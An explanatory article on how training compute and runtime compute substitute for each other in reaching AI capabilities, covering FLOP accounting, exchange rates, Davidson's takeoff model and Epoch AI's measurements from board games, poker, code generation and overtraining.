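# Trading training compute against runtime compute to reach a given AI capability

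## Training compute, runtime compute and the exchange between them

Developers produce an AI model, such as a large language model, by using computation to adjust the model's internal numbers over a large body of data. The total computation used to produce the model is its training compute. Each use of the finished model takes more computation, called runtime compute, which much of the literature calls inference compute or test-time compute. On many tasks, a developer can reach the same performance either with a large training run and quick answers, or with a smaller training run and a model that works longer on each answer. The two kinds of compute are therefore partial substitutes. How well one substitutes for the other affects what AI systems cost and how early a given capability appears.

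Training compute and runtime compute are both measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. The amounts of compute range from billions of FLOP to more than 10²⁶, so researchers compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of 10, two are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.

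### Counting the FLOP

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and its adjustable numbers are its parameters. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, two approximations do most of the counting:

- training takes about 6ND FLOP;
- running the model takes about 2N FLOP per token.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the compute needed to run and train a language model from the structure of the transformer, the standard design for such models. In the forward pass, when a token passes through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which uses the model's error to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much compute as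 the forward pass, so training takes about 6N operations per token in total.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²², FLOP. At runtime, the model uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. The training run therefore uses as much compute as 3 billion such answers.

For mixture-of-experts models, N in these approximations means the active parameters, because each token passes through only part of the network. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates Trinity Large's training compute at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 13 billion active parameters (out of 400 billion) and 17 trillion tokens.

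Both formulas also leave out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention increases the 2N by a fraction of about n/(12d), where n is the length of the text in tokens and d is the width of the network. At a width of 10,000, the increase is under 1% for the 1,000-token texts of 2020. It is about 100% for a text of 120,000 tokens, close to the longest text length that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses to represent the work of AI agents. So when a model reasons at great length, its compute grows somewhat faster than the number of tokens.

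The same analysis, by a research group that tracks AI trends, also found that a chip generating text spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so a FLOP count understates the chip time needed to generate each token.

### One answer and all answers

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took far more compute than producing a single answer with it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts the training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, for 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Processing one token takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so training took roughly as much compute as processing 10¹² tokens. The ratio is 6ND/2N, or 3D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so it depends on the amount of training text and not on the size of the model. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's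 Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3's.

A 1,000-token answer from GPT-3 thus took about a billionth of the compute used to train it. A million times more compute for that answer would still be only a thousandth of the training compute. For a single hard problem, extra runtime compute is almost negligible compared with the compute for a bigger training run.

Runtime compute adds up over a model's whole life. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A modern model at the time was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took about three times as much compute as a token at runtime. One year of answers therefore took about as much compute as the training run. Using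 thirty times as much runtime compute would be unnoticeable on one answer, but it would multiply the compute for the whole year's answers by thirty.

Volumes have grown a great deal since, and Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter across all providers, growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve users and half for research and development, which covers far more than final training runs.

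Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes training compute from runtime compute by how many answers each improves. Developers spend training compute up front, and it improves every later answer. Runtime compute improves only the current answer, but developers can save it for questions that are hard or valuable enough to justify it.

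### The equal-performance curve

Many combinations of training compute and runtime compute per question will reach a given standard on a task, such as 70% on a particular exam. These combinations form an equal-performance curve on a plot with training compute on one axis and runtime compute on the other, both on logarithmic scales. Moving along the curve trades one kind of compute for the other while keeping the score the same.

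The exchange rate, written r, is the number of OOMs of runtime compute that a developer must add to save one OOM of training compute at equal performance. If T₁ and I₁ are the training and runtime compute at the starting point, and T₂ and I₂ those at the new one, then

r = log₁₀(I₂/I₁) ÷ log₁₀(T₁/T₂).

Suppose a model trained with 10 times less compute needs 30 times more runtime compute to match the original. Training compute falls by 1 OOM and runtime compute rises by log₁₀ 30, or about 1.5 OOMs, so r is about 1.5. A low r means that replacing training compute takes relatively little extra runtime compute.

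If r were the same everywhere, the curve would be a straight line and the product of I and Tʳ would stay constant along it. Epoch AI uses this rule in a simple model of AI output, with r set to about 1, a value it describes as substantially uncertain. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a similar rule of thumb that one more OOM of runtime compute often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training (the main phase of training, on general text). That puts r between 1 and 2.

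Real curves bend, though. The figures below are invented, but the shape is the typical one.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Runtime compute per task (FLOP) | r for the step from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 |
| 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 1.5 |
| 10²³ | 10²² | 4 |
| 10²² | no amount is enough | – |

At the high end of training compute, a tenfold larger training run saves only a tenth of the runtime compute, so there is little reason to do one. Near the low end, saving training compute requires sharply more runtime compute, until no further exchange is possible. The exchange range is the number of OOMs that a developer can exchange before r becomes prohibitive. If a developer starts from 10²⁶ FLOP and treats any r above 3 as prohibitive, the range is 2 OOMs of training compute, in exchange for 3 OOMs of runtime compute. The cut-off is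 a matter of choice, and a claim about the range is ambiguous unless it specifies whether it counts training or runtime compute.

Recent models show roughly this pattern. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) sorted benchmark scores by training compute and tokens used, and found that equal scores traced rough L-shapes. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two figures differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2.

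A rate measured in tokens can differ from one measured in FLOP by enough to change the conclusion, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers had split the tenfold difference in training compute evenly between model size and data, the weaker models would have about a third as many active parameters. Their runtime compute would then be only about 4.5 times higher, and r would fall to roughly 0.7. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed split, which may not hold because developers choose model sizes for many reasons.

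The curve also applies to only one task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models that act as agents, notes that gains from runtime compute depend on the task and on the method used to search for or check answers. A developer may be able to trade training compute for runtime compute over a wide range in programming, but hardly at all in recalling obscure facts.

### Ways to move along the curve

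Longer reasoning, repeated sampling and tree search all go in the direction of less training compute and more runtime compute.

In longer reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and every step uses tokens. In repeated sampling, it attempts the same problem k times, using k times the compute. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one is correct, called coverage or pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right 5% of the time has a coverage of 92% after 50 attempts. A verifier must then pick out the correct attempt. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, or a second model trained to score answers. Zhao points out that the formula is optimistic because attempts that share a misconception fail together. Tree search works on partial solutions. The system branches into several possible next steps, scores them, and explores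 the promising branches further, much as a chess program does with moves.

Overtraining, pruning and distillation go the other way, toward more training compute and less runtime compute.

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more data than would minimise training compute for a given capability. The usual reference point is about 20 tokens per parameter, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. According to figures in *ÜberWeb*, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter. It took slightly more training compute than GPT-3 and uses about a hundredth as much compute per token to run. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little to a network's output, so later tokens pass through a smaller model. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger or slower system so that it can reproduce them with less compute.

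Developers can combine techniques from the two groups. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that a fixed runtime budget of C FLOP allows k = C/(2N) samples from a model with N parameters, so a model half the size can be sampled twice as many times. This gives developers who expect to sample repeatedly a reason to overtrain as well.

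### Why the exchange matters for AI takeoff

Forecasts of AI progress often start from training compute. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms in 2025 need a tenth as many FLOP as those in 2020 to get the same result, a 2025 training run has ten times the effective compute of a 2020 run that used the same physical compute. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating all of it and beyond. For his calculations, Davidson sets the start at 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the end at 100%. His best guess is that the training run for the 100% milestone takes 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than the run for the 20% milestone,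 and he considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

An estimate like this links each capability to a training run of a certain size. But if running a weaker model for longer can match a stronger model, a capability can arrive before the training run that forecasters thought it needed. If a capability takes a run of 10²⁸ FLOP at ordinary runtime compute, then with r at 1.5 and an exchange range of 2 OOMs of training compute, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can reach it using 1,000 times the runtime compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the smaller run comes nearly three years before the larger one, so the capability would be available that much earlier at the higher runtime compute.

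However, only a small number of copies of it could run. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson distinguishes between tasks AI can perform and tasks it can automate. If an AI could do half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, it would replace almost nobody. Automation depends on the number of AI workers, meaning running copies, or groups of copies, that each do the work of one person. If every AI worker needs 1,000 times as much compute, the same chips support a thousandth as many workers.

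The exchange also matters for regulation, since some proposed rules apply only to training runs above a certain number of FLOP. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects depend on whether the extra runtime compute is used to serve outside users or to train the developer's own further models.

Four views compete on how much of this to expect:

- Runtime compute can stand in for several OOMs of training, a possibility that Davidson builds into the Full Takeoff Model, his economic simulation of takeoff.
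- The exchange works only over a short range, as measurements that Villalobos and Atkinson published in 2023 suggest for most tasks.
- Runtime compute does replace training, but at a price that recurs with every task and usually makes the larger training run the better buy.
- Training compute and runtime compute do different jobs, one fixing which tasks AI can do and the other how many AI workers can do them, so a forecast should model them as separate inputs.

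## The case that runtime compute can replace orders of magnitude of training

The case for a wide exchange range rests on a surplus of chips. Davidson estimates that the computers used to train the first AI able to do all cognitive work could then run far more copies of it than there are workers in the world. If this spare runtime compute can make up for a smaller training run, developers can automate cognitive work with a weaker model, years before anyone could carry out the full run.

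### Two conditions for automating a task

Davidson makes this argument within the Full Takeoff Model (FTM). According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's core is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each uses capital, human labour and effective compute, and the outputs determine the capital, compute and automation in the next time step. The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the largest training run so far. When AI does more of the research, hardware and software improve faster, and the next training run is larger.

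Davidson uses "AGI" for AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess is that training it would take 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, and that 10³² FLOP would be enough for 20% of tasks. The higher figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, which estimates the training compute for advanced AI partly by comparison with brains. Its median for AI that transforms the economy is 10³⁵ FLOP, and Davidson adds one OOM because he expects AGI to be harder. The model's code derives the rest of the scale from the distance between his two points:

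| Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | Training requirement (FLOP with 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

Automating a task in the FTM also requires enough AI workers to replace the people who do it now. The full *Takeoff speeds report* defines replacement by output. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion comparable ones. Earlier automation raises the number of AI workers needed for the remaining tasks, because people move into them, for example from writing emails to programming.

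In Davidson's simulations, the bottleneck is nearly always training compute. By the time a training run is large enough for AI to do a task, there are usually more than enough chips to replace everyone who does it. This makes it attractive to use the surplus runtime compute in place of some training.

### Trillions of AI workers

Davidson's best guess is that running one AGI takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, again with 2020 algorithms. A training run of 10³⁶ FLOP spread over a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, needs chips that deliver about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s. If the developer then runs the trained model on those chips, it gets about 3 trillion AI workers. Davidson's figure, which includes some further assumptions, is about 10 trillion. Shortening the training run to four months would also give about 10 trillion.

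Better software does not change this count if it reduces training compute and runtime compute by the same factor, because the count depends on the ratio between them. One such AI worker would use about 7 × 10²² FLOP in a human work year of 2,000 hours, so training the AGI takes 13 OOMs more compute than a year of its work.

A footnote in the full report gives a much more cautious estimate, that the world would be "not too far off" being able to run 1 billion AGIs when the first one is trained. That is four OOMs below 10 trillion, and those four OOMs are the entire surplus in Davidson's main example.

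In that example, a developer trains a model with 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI requires, and then runs it on enough chips to run 100 billion AGIs. Because the model is weaker than AGI, it perhaps produces only as much as 1 billion AGIs would. Two OOMs of runtime compute have replaced two OOMs of training, so the exchange rate r is 1. Elsewhere in the same summary, Davidson supposes that a training run 10 times too small needs 100 times the thinking time, which makes r equal to 2. Both values are illustrative rather than measured.

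The choice of 100 billion is easy to miss, but it matters. A developer who settles for a smaller training run is usually acting at an earlier date, when there are fewer chips of every kind. The surplus is therefore smaller too. Let A be the surplus in OOMs at the time of the full training run, meaning that the chips could run 10ᴬ times as many AI workers as the job needs. If runtime compute shrinks in step with the training run, then saving x OOMs of training leaves a surplus of A − x, and the exchange uses up rx of it. The largest possible saving is

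x = A ÷ (1 + r).

With 10 trillion AI workers available and 1 billion needed, A is 4. The saving is 2 OOMs if r is 1, as in Davidson's example, and 1.3 OOMs if r is 2. Davidson thinks this tradeoff could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more. Saving 3 OOMs with r at 1 would require a surplus of 6 OOMs, so the output of 10 million AGIs would have to be enough for the job.

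### What the extra compute has to accomplish

Davidson's evidence that runtime compute can replace training compute comes from particular tasks. He cites Andy Jones's 2021 experiments on board games, systems that write code or search the web, and an OpenAI result in which picking the best of 100 solutions to a mathematics problem helped as much as using a model 30 times larger. He writes that in such cases, letting a model think for longer often has the same effect as several orders of magnitude of extra training.

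Full automation requires much more. The code interpolates between the points in the table above, which implies that a model trained with 10³⁴ FLOP can perform about 56% of cognitive tasks by value. Runtime compute would then have to enable the other 44%, which by construction are the tasks that need the most training. Improvement on problems that a model sometimes solves is weak evidence that runtime compute would help with problems it never solves.

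Davidson's example also treats a very large number of weaker workers as a substitute for a smaller number of better ones. That is reasonable for some work, such as fixing a bug, where a hundred mediocre programmers can try a hundred fixes and the test suite will identify the one that works. But if none of a hundred people understands a proof, working together usually won't help them understand it. Extra runtime compute might do better if each AI worker uses it to reason for longer, because later steps can build on earlier ones, though answers would also take longer.

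That wait may be less of a problem for AI than for people. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on Davidson's draft, raises the possibility that artificial networks gain more from the exchange than brains do, because they can perform successive steps faster. An AI worker could then do months' worth of thinking in much less time, if the model can sustain such a long line of thought.

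### The effect on Davidson's forecasts

Including the tradeoff between training and runtime compute in the FTM brings the best-guess date of full automation forward by about 5 years. Few other features of the model change the date as much. When Davidson compares his forecasts with those of Biological Anchors, he attributes about 6 years to the help that AI short of AGI gives to research and economic growth, and about 2 years to faster growth in spending on training.

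The figure of 5 years fits the rest of his estimates. Once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips in their largest run, he expects human investment alone to increase the run's effective compute by about 0.4 OOMs a year. At that rate, a saving of 2 OOMs equals 5 years of growth. It equals fewer years if AI is already speeding up research by then, and more if the exchange saves 3 OOMs.

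The reviewer read a draft with the exchange switched off and rated this a high-severity problem, because the results were so sensitive to the exchange and developers would very probably make it in practice. The published model includes the exchange, though users can still switch it off in the playground, the model's interactive version. Davidson names the use of abundant runtime compute as one reason why his median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than the median from Biological Anchors. The playground's default date for full automation is about 2040. A table in Davidson's summary gives 2044 for the same training requirement, but appears to leave the exchange out.

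Davidson caps the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that runtime compute can replace, and ranks this cap seventh among the parameters that matter for takeoff speed. The training requirement for AGI ranks first, followed by the effective FLOP gap, which is the difference between the training requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks.

The ranking is a rough guide. According to the instructions in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* code repository, it comes from changing one parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value, keeping all the others at their best guesses, and measuring how much the length of takeoff changes. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this analysis superficial. It is especially uninformative about the exchange, because the exchange's value depends on the surplus and therefore on the training requirement. The reviewer asked for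 a version that averages over the other parameters' possible values and also tests parameters in pairs, which would capture this dependence.

The seventh-place ranking also applies only to the length of takeoff. If the tradeoff brings the 20% and 100% milestones forward by similar amounts, the time between them hardly changes, even though both arrive years earlier.

### Whether the exchange has a ceiling

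Davidson's draft, as the reviewer quotes it, says the empirical evidence typically suggested that runtime compute can replace training compute for at least a few orders of magnitude, but no further "without additional tricks". The theoretical argument, however, seemed to support continuing the trade almost indefinitely. The reviewer saw no conflict between theory and evidence, because their own theoretical model allows the trade for no more than about 3 orders of magnitude.

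A small calculation shows how theory can support either answer. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, that all of them must be right, and that a model's error rate per step triples with each OOM of training it loses. These numbers are invented. If the system can recognise a correct result only when the whole task is finished, it has to repeat the task from the beginning until one attempt succeeds:

| Training compute | Error rate per step | Average attempts needed | r for the step from the row above |
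|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1% | 3 | – |
| 10 times less | 3% | 21 | 0.9 |
| 100 times less | 9% | 12,000 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 times less | 27% | 5 × 10¹³ | 9.6 |

Replacing the first order of magnitude of training compute takes little runtime compute, the second takes a lot, and the third takes an impractical amount. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, which would lower each rate by perhaps 0.5, but the pattern would be the same.

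Now suppose the system can check every step and repeat only the ones that went wrong. Even at an error rate of 27%, a step takes 1.4 attempts on average. Leaving aside the compute for the checks, a thousandfold reduction in training then requires only about a third more runtime compute. The model's exchange range can be short or long depending on what we assume about checking, so a theoretical argument can't establish where the ceiling is unless it specifies how the system finds its mistakes.

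The reviewer also doubted that such progress would be smooth. They saw chain-of-thought prompting, a form of longer reasoning, as a qualitative advance that ordinary measures of algorithmic efficiency could not capture, and they would not have been shocked if another trick of that kind had led to full automation within a few years. On this view, each new method changes the exchange rate between training and runtime compute, so a cap estimated from the methods of 2023 may not apply to later ones.

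### Who would pay for it

An AI worker that uses 100 times as much compute costs 100 times as much to run. The full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that running the computation of a human brain on rented chips would cost about $10 an hour, using a standard median estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At the same price, an AI worker that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s costs $100 an hour. If it also has to make up for 2 missing OOMs of training at an r of 1, it costs $10,000 an hour, which is more than almost any employer pays for an hour of a person's work.

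Prices and algorithms improve a great deal in the FTM before full automation, so the dollar figures would be far lower by then. But the hundredfold disadvantage compared with a fully trained model would remain. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run. In that case, he writes, the date when automation becomes profitable is more meaningful than the date when AI can first perform the task.

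Critics of the model have made a stronger version of this objection. If fitting AI into existing work is difficult and expensive, employers may want only models that are cheap to run. The exchange could then be technically possible but contribute little to automation, because nobody would buy the result. This could also overturn one of Davidson's general conclusions, that for a given AGI training requirement, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. Takeoff is slower and AGI arrives later when the FTM has no exchange, an effective FLOP gap of 7 OOMs instead of 4, and AI that is a poorer substitute for human researchers.

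The strength of the objection depends on whether the surplus of chips is real. If there were enough chips for 10 trillion AI workers, chip owners would run out of better uses for them and the price of runtime compute should fall. However, the same report warns that demand for chips could push prices back up once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy. AI developers are the most likely to pay high prices, since faster research is worth more to them than an hour of clerical work is to an ordinary firm. The FTM assumes that the share of the world's compute used to run AI for software research rises quickly to about 20% once investors recognise AI's economic potential.

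### If AGI needs less training

The surplus exists because Davidson's training requirement is so large. If each AI worker still needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, reducing the training requirement by an OOM also reduces the number of AI workers that the training chips can run by an OOM. The table below applies the formula for x to several training requirements, assuming a four-month run and an r of 1. One column is for replacing 1 billion workers across the economy, and the other is for running 100,000 AI researchers, a little more than the tens of thousands of people Davidson counted in software research for leading AI systems.

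| Training requirement for AGI (FLOP) | AI workers the training chips can run | OOMs of training saved, 1 billion workers | OOMs of training saved, 100,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10 trillion | 2 | 4 |
| 10³⁴ | 100 billion | 1 | 3 |
| 2 × 10³² | 2 billion | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 10³⁰ | 10 million | none | 1 |
| 10²⁸ | 100,000 | none | none |

The last row matches Davidson's caveat that if AGI takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, there may be too few copies of it to speed up research significantly. Runtime compute would then be the scarce input, and a method that uses more of it to save training compute would make the shortage worse.

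Holding the runtime requirement fixed is probably too pessimistic, because a smaller training run usually produces a smaller model. If developers use about 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while runtime compute per token grows only in proportion to it. At that ratio, an AGI trained on 10²⁸ FLOP would have about 9 trillion parameters, and its training chips could generate about 55 million tokens a second. If an AI worker needs 10 tokens a second, which is a guess, those chips could run 5 million workers, which is fifty times the figure in the table but far short of a billion.

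Newer data have moved the FTM far down this table. An early 2025 update to the model made two main changes. It raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's measurements of training compute and algorithmic progress, and it lowered the training requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The lower requirement combines a judgement that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks with Davidson's estimate of 6 OOMs between 1% and 100% automation. Faster growth alone brings full automation forward from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone brings it forward to 2032. Both changes together bring it to late 2028. After allowing for a slowdown in spending and other uncertainties, the update's final estimate is around 2030.

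The update's numbers make exchanging runtime compute for training compute less valuable, although neither change concerns the exchange itself. At 12-fold annual growth, a 2-OOM reduction in the training requirement brings automation forward by less than two years instead of five. With a training requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, the surplus for replacing a billion workers almost disappears, though for a research workforce of 100,000 the requirement could still fall by about 2 OOMs. The update's year-by-year scenarios leave the exchange out and link automation only to the effective compute of the largest training run. The update also doesn't examine in depth the reasoning models that had just begun to use runtime compute on a large scale.

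## The case that the exchange works only over a short range

When Davidson had to cap the exchange in early 2023, the evidence came mostly from board games and a few techniques for language models. Villalobos and David Atkinson brought that evidence together in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), a report for Epoch AI. They concluded that on most tasks, a single technique saves about 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of training or runtime compute in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other, and a combination of techniques saves 2 or 3. The models behind these figures are long out of date, but the report still frames the debate. Epoch AI has since repeated that the exchange works only within a limited span, often a few OOMs, and Ruiloba Portilla compared models released up to 2026 with the 2023 estimate.

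### Training and search in Hex

The cleanest early measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained Hex agents with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game purely from self-play. Each agent has a neural network that takes in a position and outputs an estimate of who is winning and a list of promising moves. The agent uses these outputs to guide a tree search before each move.

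This design let Jones vary the two kinds of compute separately. He varied training compute by using networks of different sizes and saving them at different points in training, and runtime compute by changing the number of positions, or nodes, in the search tree. The agents all trained with 64-node trees but could play with larger or smaller ones.

Playing strength rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the slope was the same for every board size. Larger boards needed more compute to reach a given standard. On a 9×9 board, using 10 times as much training compute cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. That makes r about 1.2, and r stayed close to that value along the middle of the equal-performance curve.

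Both ends of the curve have a limit. As training increases, the search shrinks until the tree has a single node and the agent plays the network's first choice. More training still makes the agent stronger after that, but there is no search left to remove. An agent that starts with a 64-node tree can lose only 1.8 OOMs of search, and replacing them takes about 1.5 OOMs of extra training. At the other end, adding search to a fixed network brings large gains at first and then very small ones, so further improvement requires a better network.

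In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros found that training curves in Connect Four and Pentago, two other board games, resemble Jones's. That supports only half of Jones's finding, because their curves relate strength to training compute and network size but not to search.

### A factor of 100,000 in poker

Noam Brown's work on poker suggests a much wider range. Brown, who later joined OpenAI, built poker programs as a doctoral student, before neural networks took over the field. The last betting round of Texas hold 'em has about 2.5 billion possible hands, too many to work out a strategy for each, so his programs grouped similar hands into "buckets" and computed one strategy per bucket. On the podcast No Priors, he compares the number of buckets to the number of parameters in a neural network. His team went from 5,000 buckets to 30,000 and then 90,000, and each year's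 program beat the previous year's.

In 2015 the team's poker program played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost clearly. It had trained for about two months on a thousand processors, but it acted instantly during play, while the professionals stopped to think about difficult hands. Brown told No Priors he then calculated that searching during a hand would have helped as much as making the model and its training 100,000 times larger. In the previous three years, he had scaled them up by a factor of about 100. A program with search defeated top professionals in 2017.

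Taken at face value, this saves 5 OOMs of training compute, more than three times as many as Jones's agents could exchange from a 64-node tree. There are two reasons to discount it. The plot in Brown's Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), comes from a medium-sized poker game, not the full one. The comparison also gives no usable exchange rate, because the original program used so little runtime compute that any search would be an enormous multiple of it.

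The factor probably reflects the limits of the buckets as much as the strength of search. A program that puts two different hands in the same bucket can't learn the difference between them however long it trains, and adding buckets fixes this slowly. Jones's networks had already learned part of what search could add, because AlphaZero trains its network to imitate the results of its own searches. A good search will appear to replace more training in a system that is worse at learning.

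Games also suit search unusually well. A program with the exact rules of Hex can work out the position that follows any sequence of moves, and the end of the game settles who won. Few jobs have such a simulator. Even among games, the methods did not transfer easily. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown says that the tree search behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, doesn't work in poker, where players hide their cards. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move, and would have been noticeably worse than the best humans if it had played instantly. But in 2023 nobody had a comparable method for language models. Brown told Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that the compute they used at runtime was "still fixed" and that a truly general way to use more could bring huge gains.

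### How Epoch AI measured the range

Villalobos and Atkinson drew equal-performance curves for one technique at a time. They counted an exchange as efficient only where its marginal rate was better than 6 to 1, meaning that a small reduction in either training or runtime compute required an increase in the other of less than 6 times as many orders of magnitude.

That cut-off is generous. In the invented example in the first section, raising the limit on r from 3 to 6 would extend the range to 3 OOMs of training compute, in exchange for 7 OOMs of runtime compute. So a strict definition does not explain the short ranges in Epoch AI's results.

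Epoch AI later reprinted the results, which appear below with an average r for each technique (the runtime span divided by the training span).

| Technique | Training span (OOMs) | Runtime span (OOMs) | Average r | Effect of larger scale on the span | Usual practice in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy (overtraining) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | None | Least training compute |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | Falls suddenly towards zero near perfect performance | Mixed |
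| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | Slight increase | Least training compute |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | None | Least runtime compute |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 | Increase | Least runtime compute |
| Chain of thought | – | – | – | Unknown | Least runtime compute |

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system from 2022 for programming contests, illustrates repeated sampling when answers are hard to check. It generates up to a million candidate programs for a problem, discards those that fail the few example tests in the problem statement, and submits at most ten of the rest. Passing the examples doesn't prove that a program is right, and many extra candidates are therefore wasted. Villalobos and Atkinson found that AlphaCode could be trained with a tenth of the compute if it used roughly 30 times as much at runtime.

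The row for tasks with easily checked answers is the main exception, because one correct answer among millions is enough. It is also the least certain row, since its figures of 3 and 6 OOMs are extrapolated well beyond the data. Villalobos and Atkinson advised readers to treat them with scepticism. They doubted that many economically important tasks would qualify, but mentioned hacking and chip design as candidates.

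### Why overtraining runs out

The 2023 work gives two figures for overtraining, both points on the same curve. In the table, 1.2 OOMs of extra training compute saves 0.7 OOMs of runtime compute. According to the text, a developer could match Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model, with 2 OOMs more training compute and 1 OOM less runtime compute. The formula from the Chinchilla study shows why the figures differ.

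The study fitted a model's prediction error, called its loss, as

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and E, A and B are constants. The second term is the error from having too small a model and the third is the error from having too little data. A developer who shrinks the model makes the second term larger, and must add enough data to make the third term smaller by the same amount. Training compute is proportional to N × D and runtime compute per token to N. Starting from the model that minimises training compute, the formula gives:

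| Model size | Runtime compute saved (OOMs) | Extra training compute needed (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| One third | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| One fifth | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One sixth | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| One eighth | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| One tenth | 1.0 | 4.9 |

The marginal rate reaches 6 to 1 when the developer has saved 0.8 OOMs of runtime compute and added 1.2 OOMs of training. This is close to Epoch AI's row, and small changes in the fitted exponents would account for the difference. Continuing to 2 OOMs of training brings the total runtime saving to 0.9 OOMs, which rounds to the 1 OOM in the text, but the marginal rate is then about 12 to 1, far beyond the cut-off. The table counts only the efficient part of the curve, and the Chinchilla example continues past it.

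The formula also explains why the span doesn't change with scale. Whatever the size of the training run, the error from model size is 45% of the reducible loss at the starting point, and the error from data is 55%. Once the model is about a tenth of its original size, the error from model size alone equals the original reducible loss, so no amount of data can compensate.

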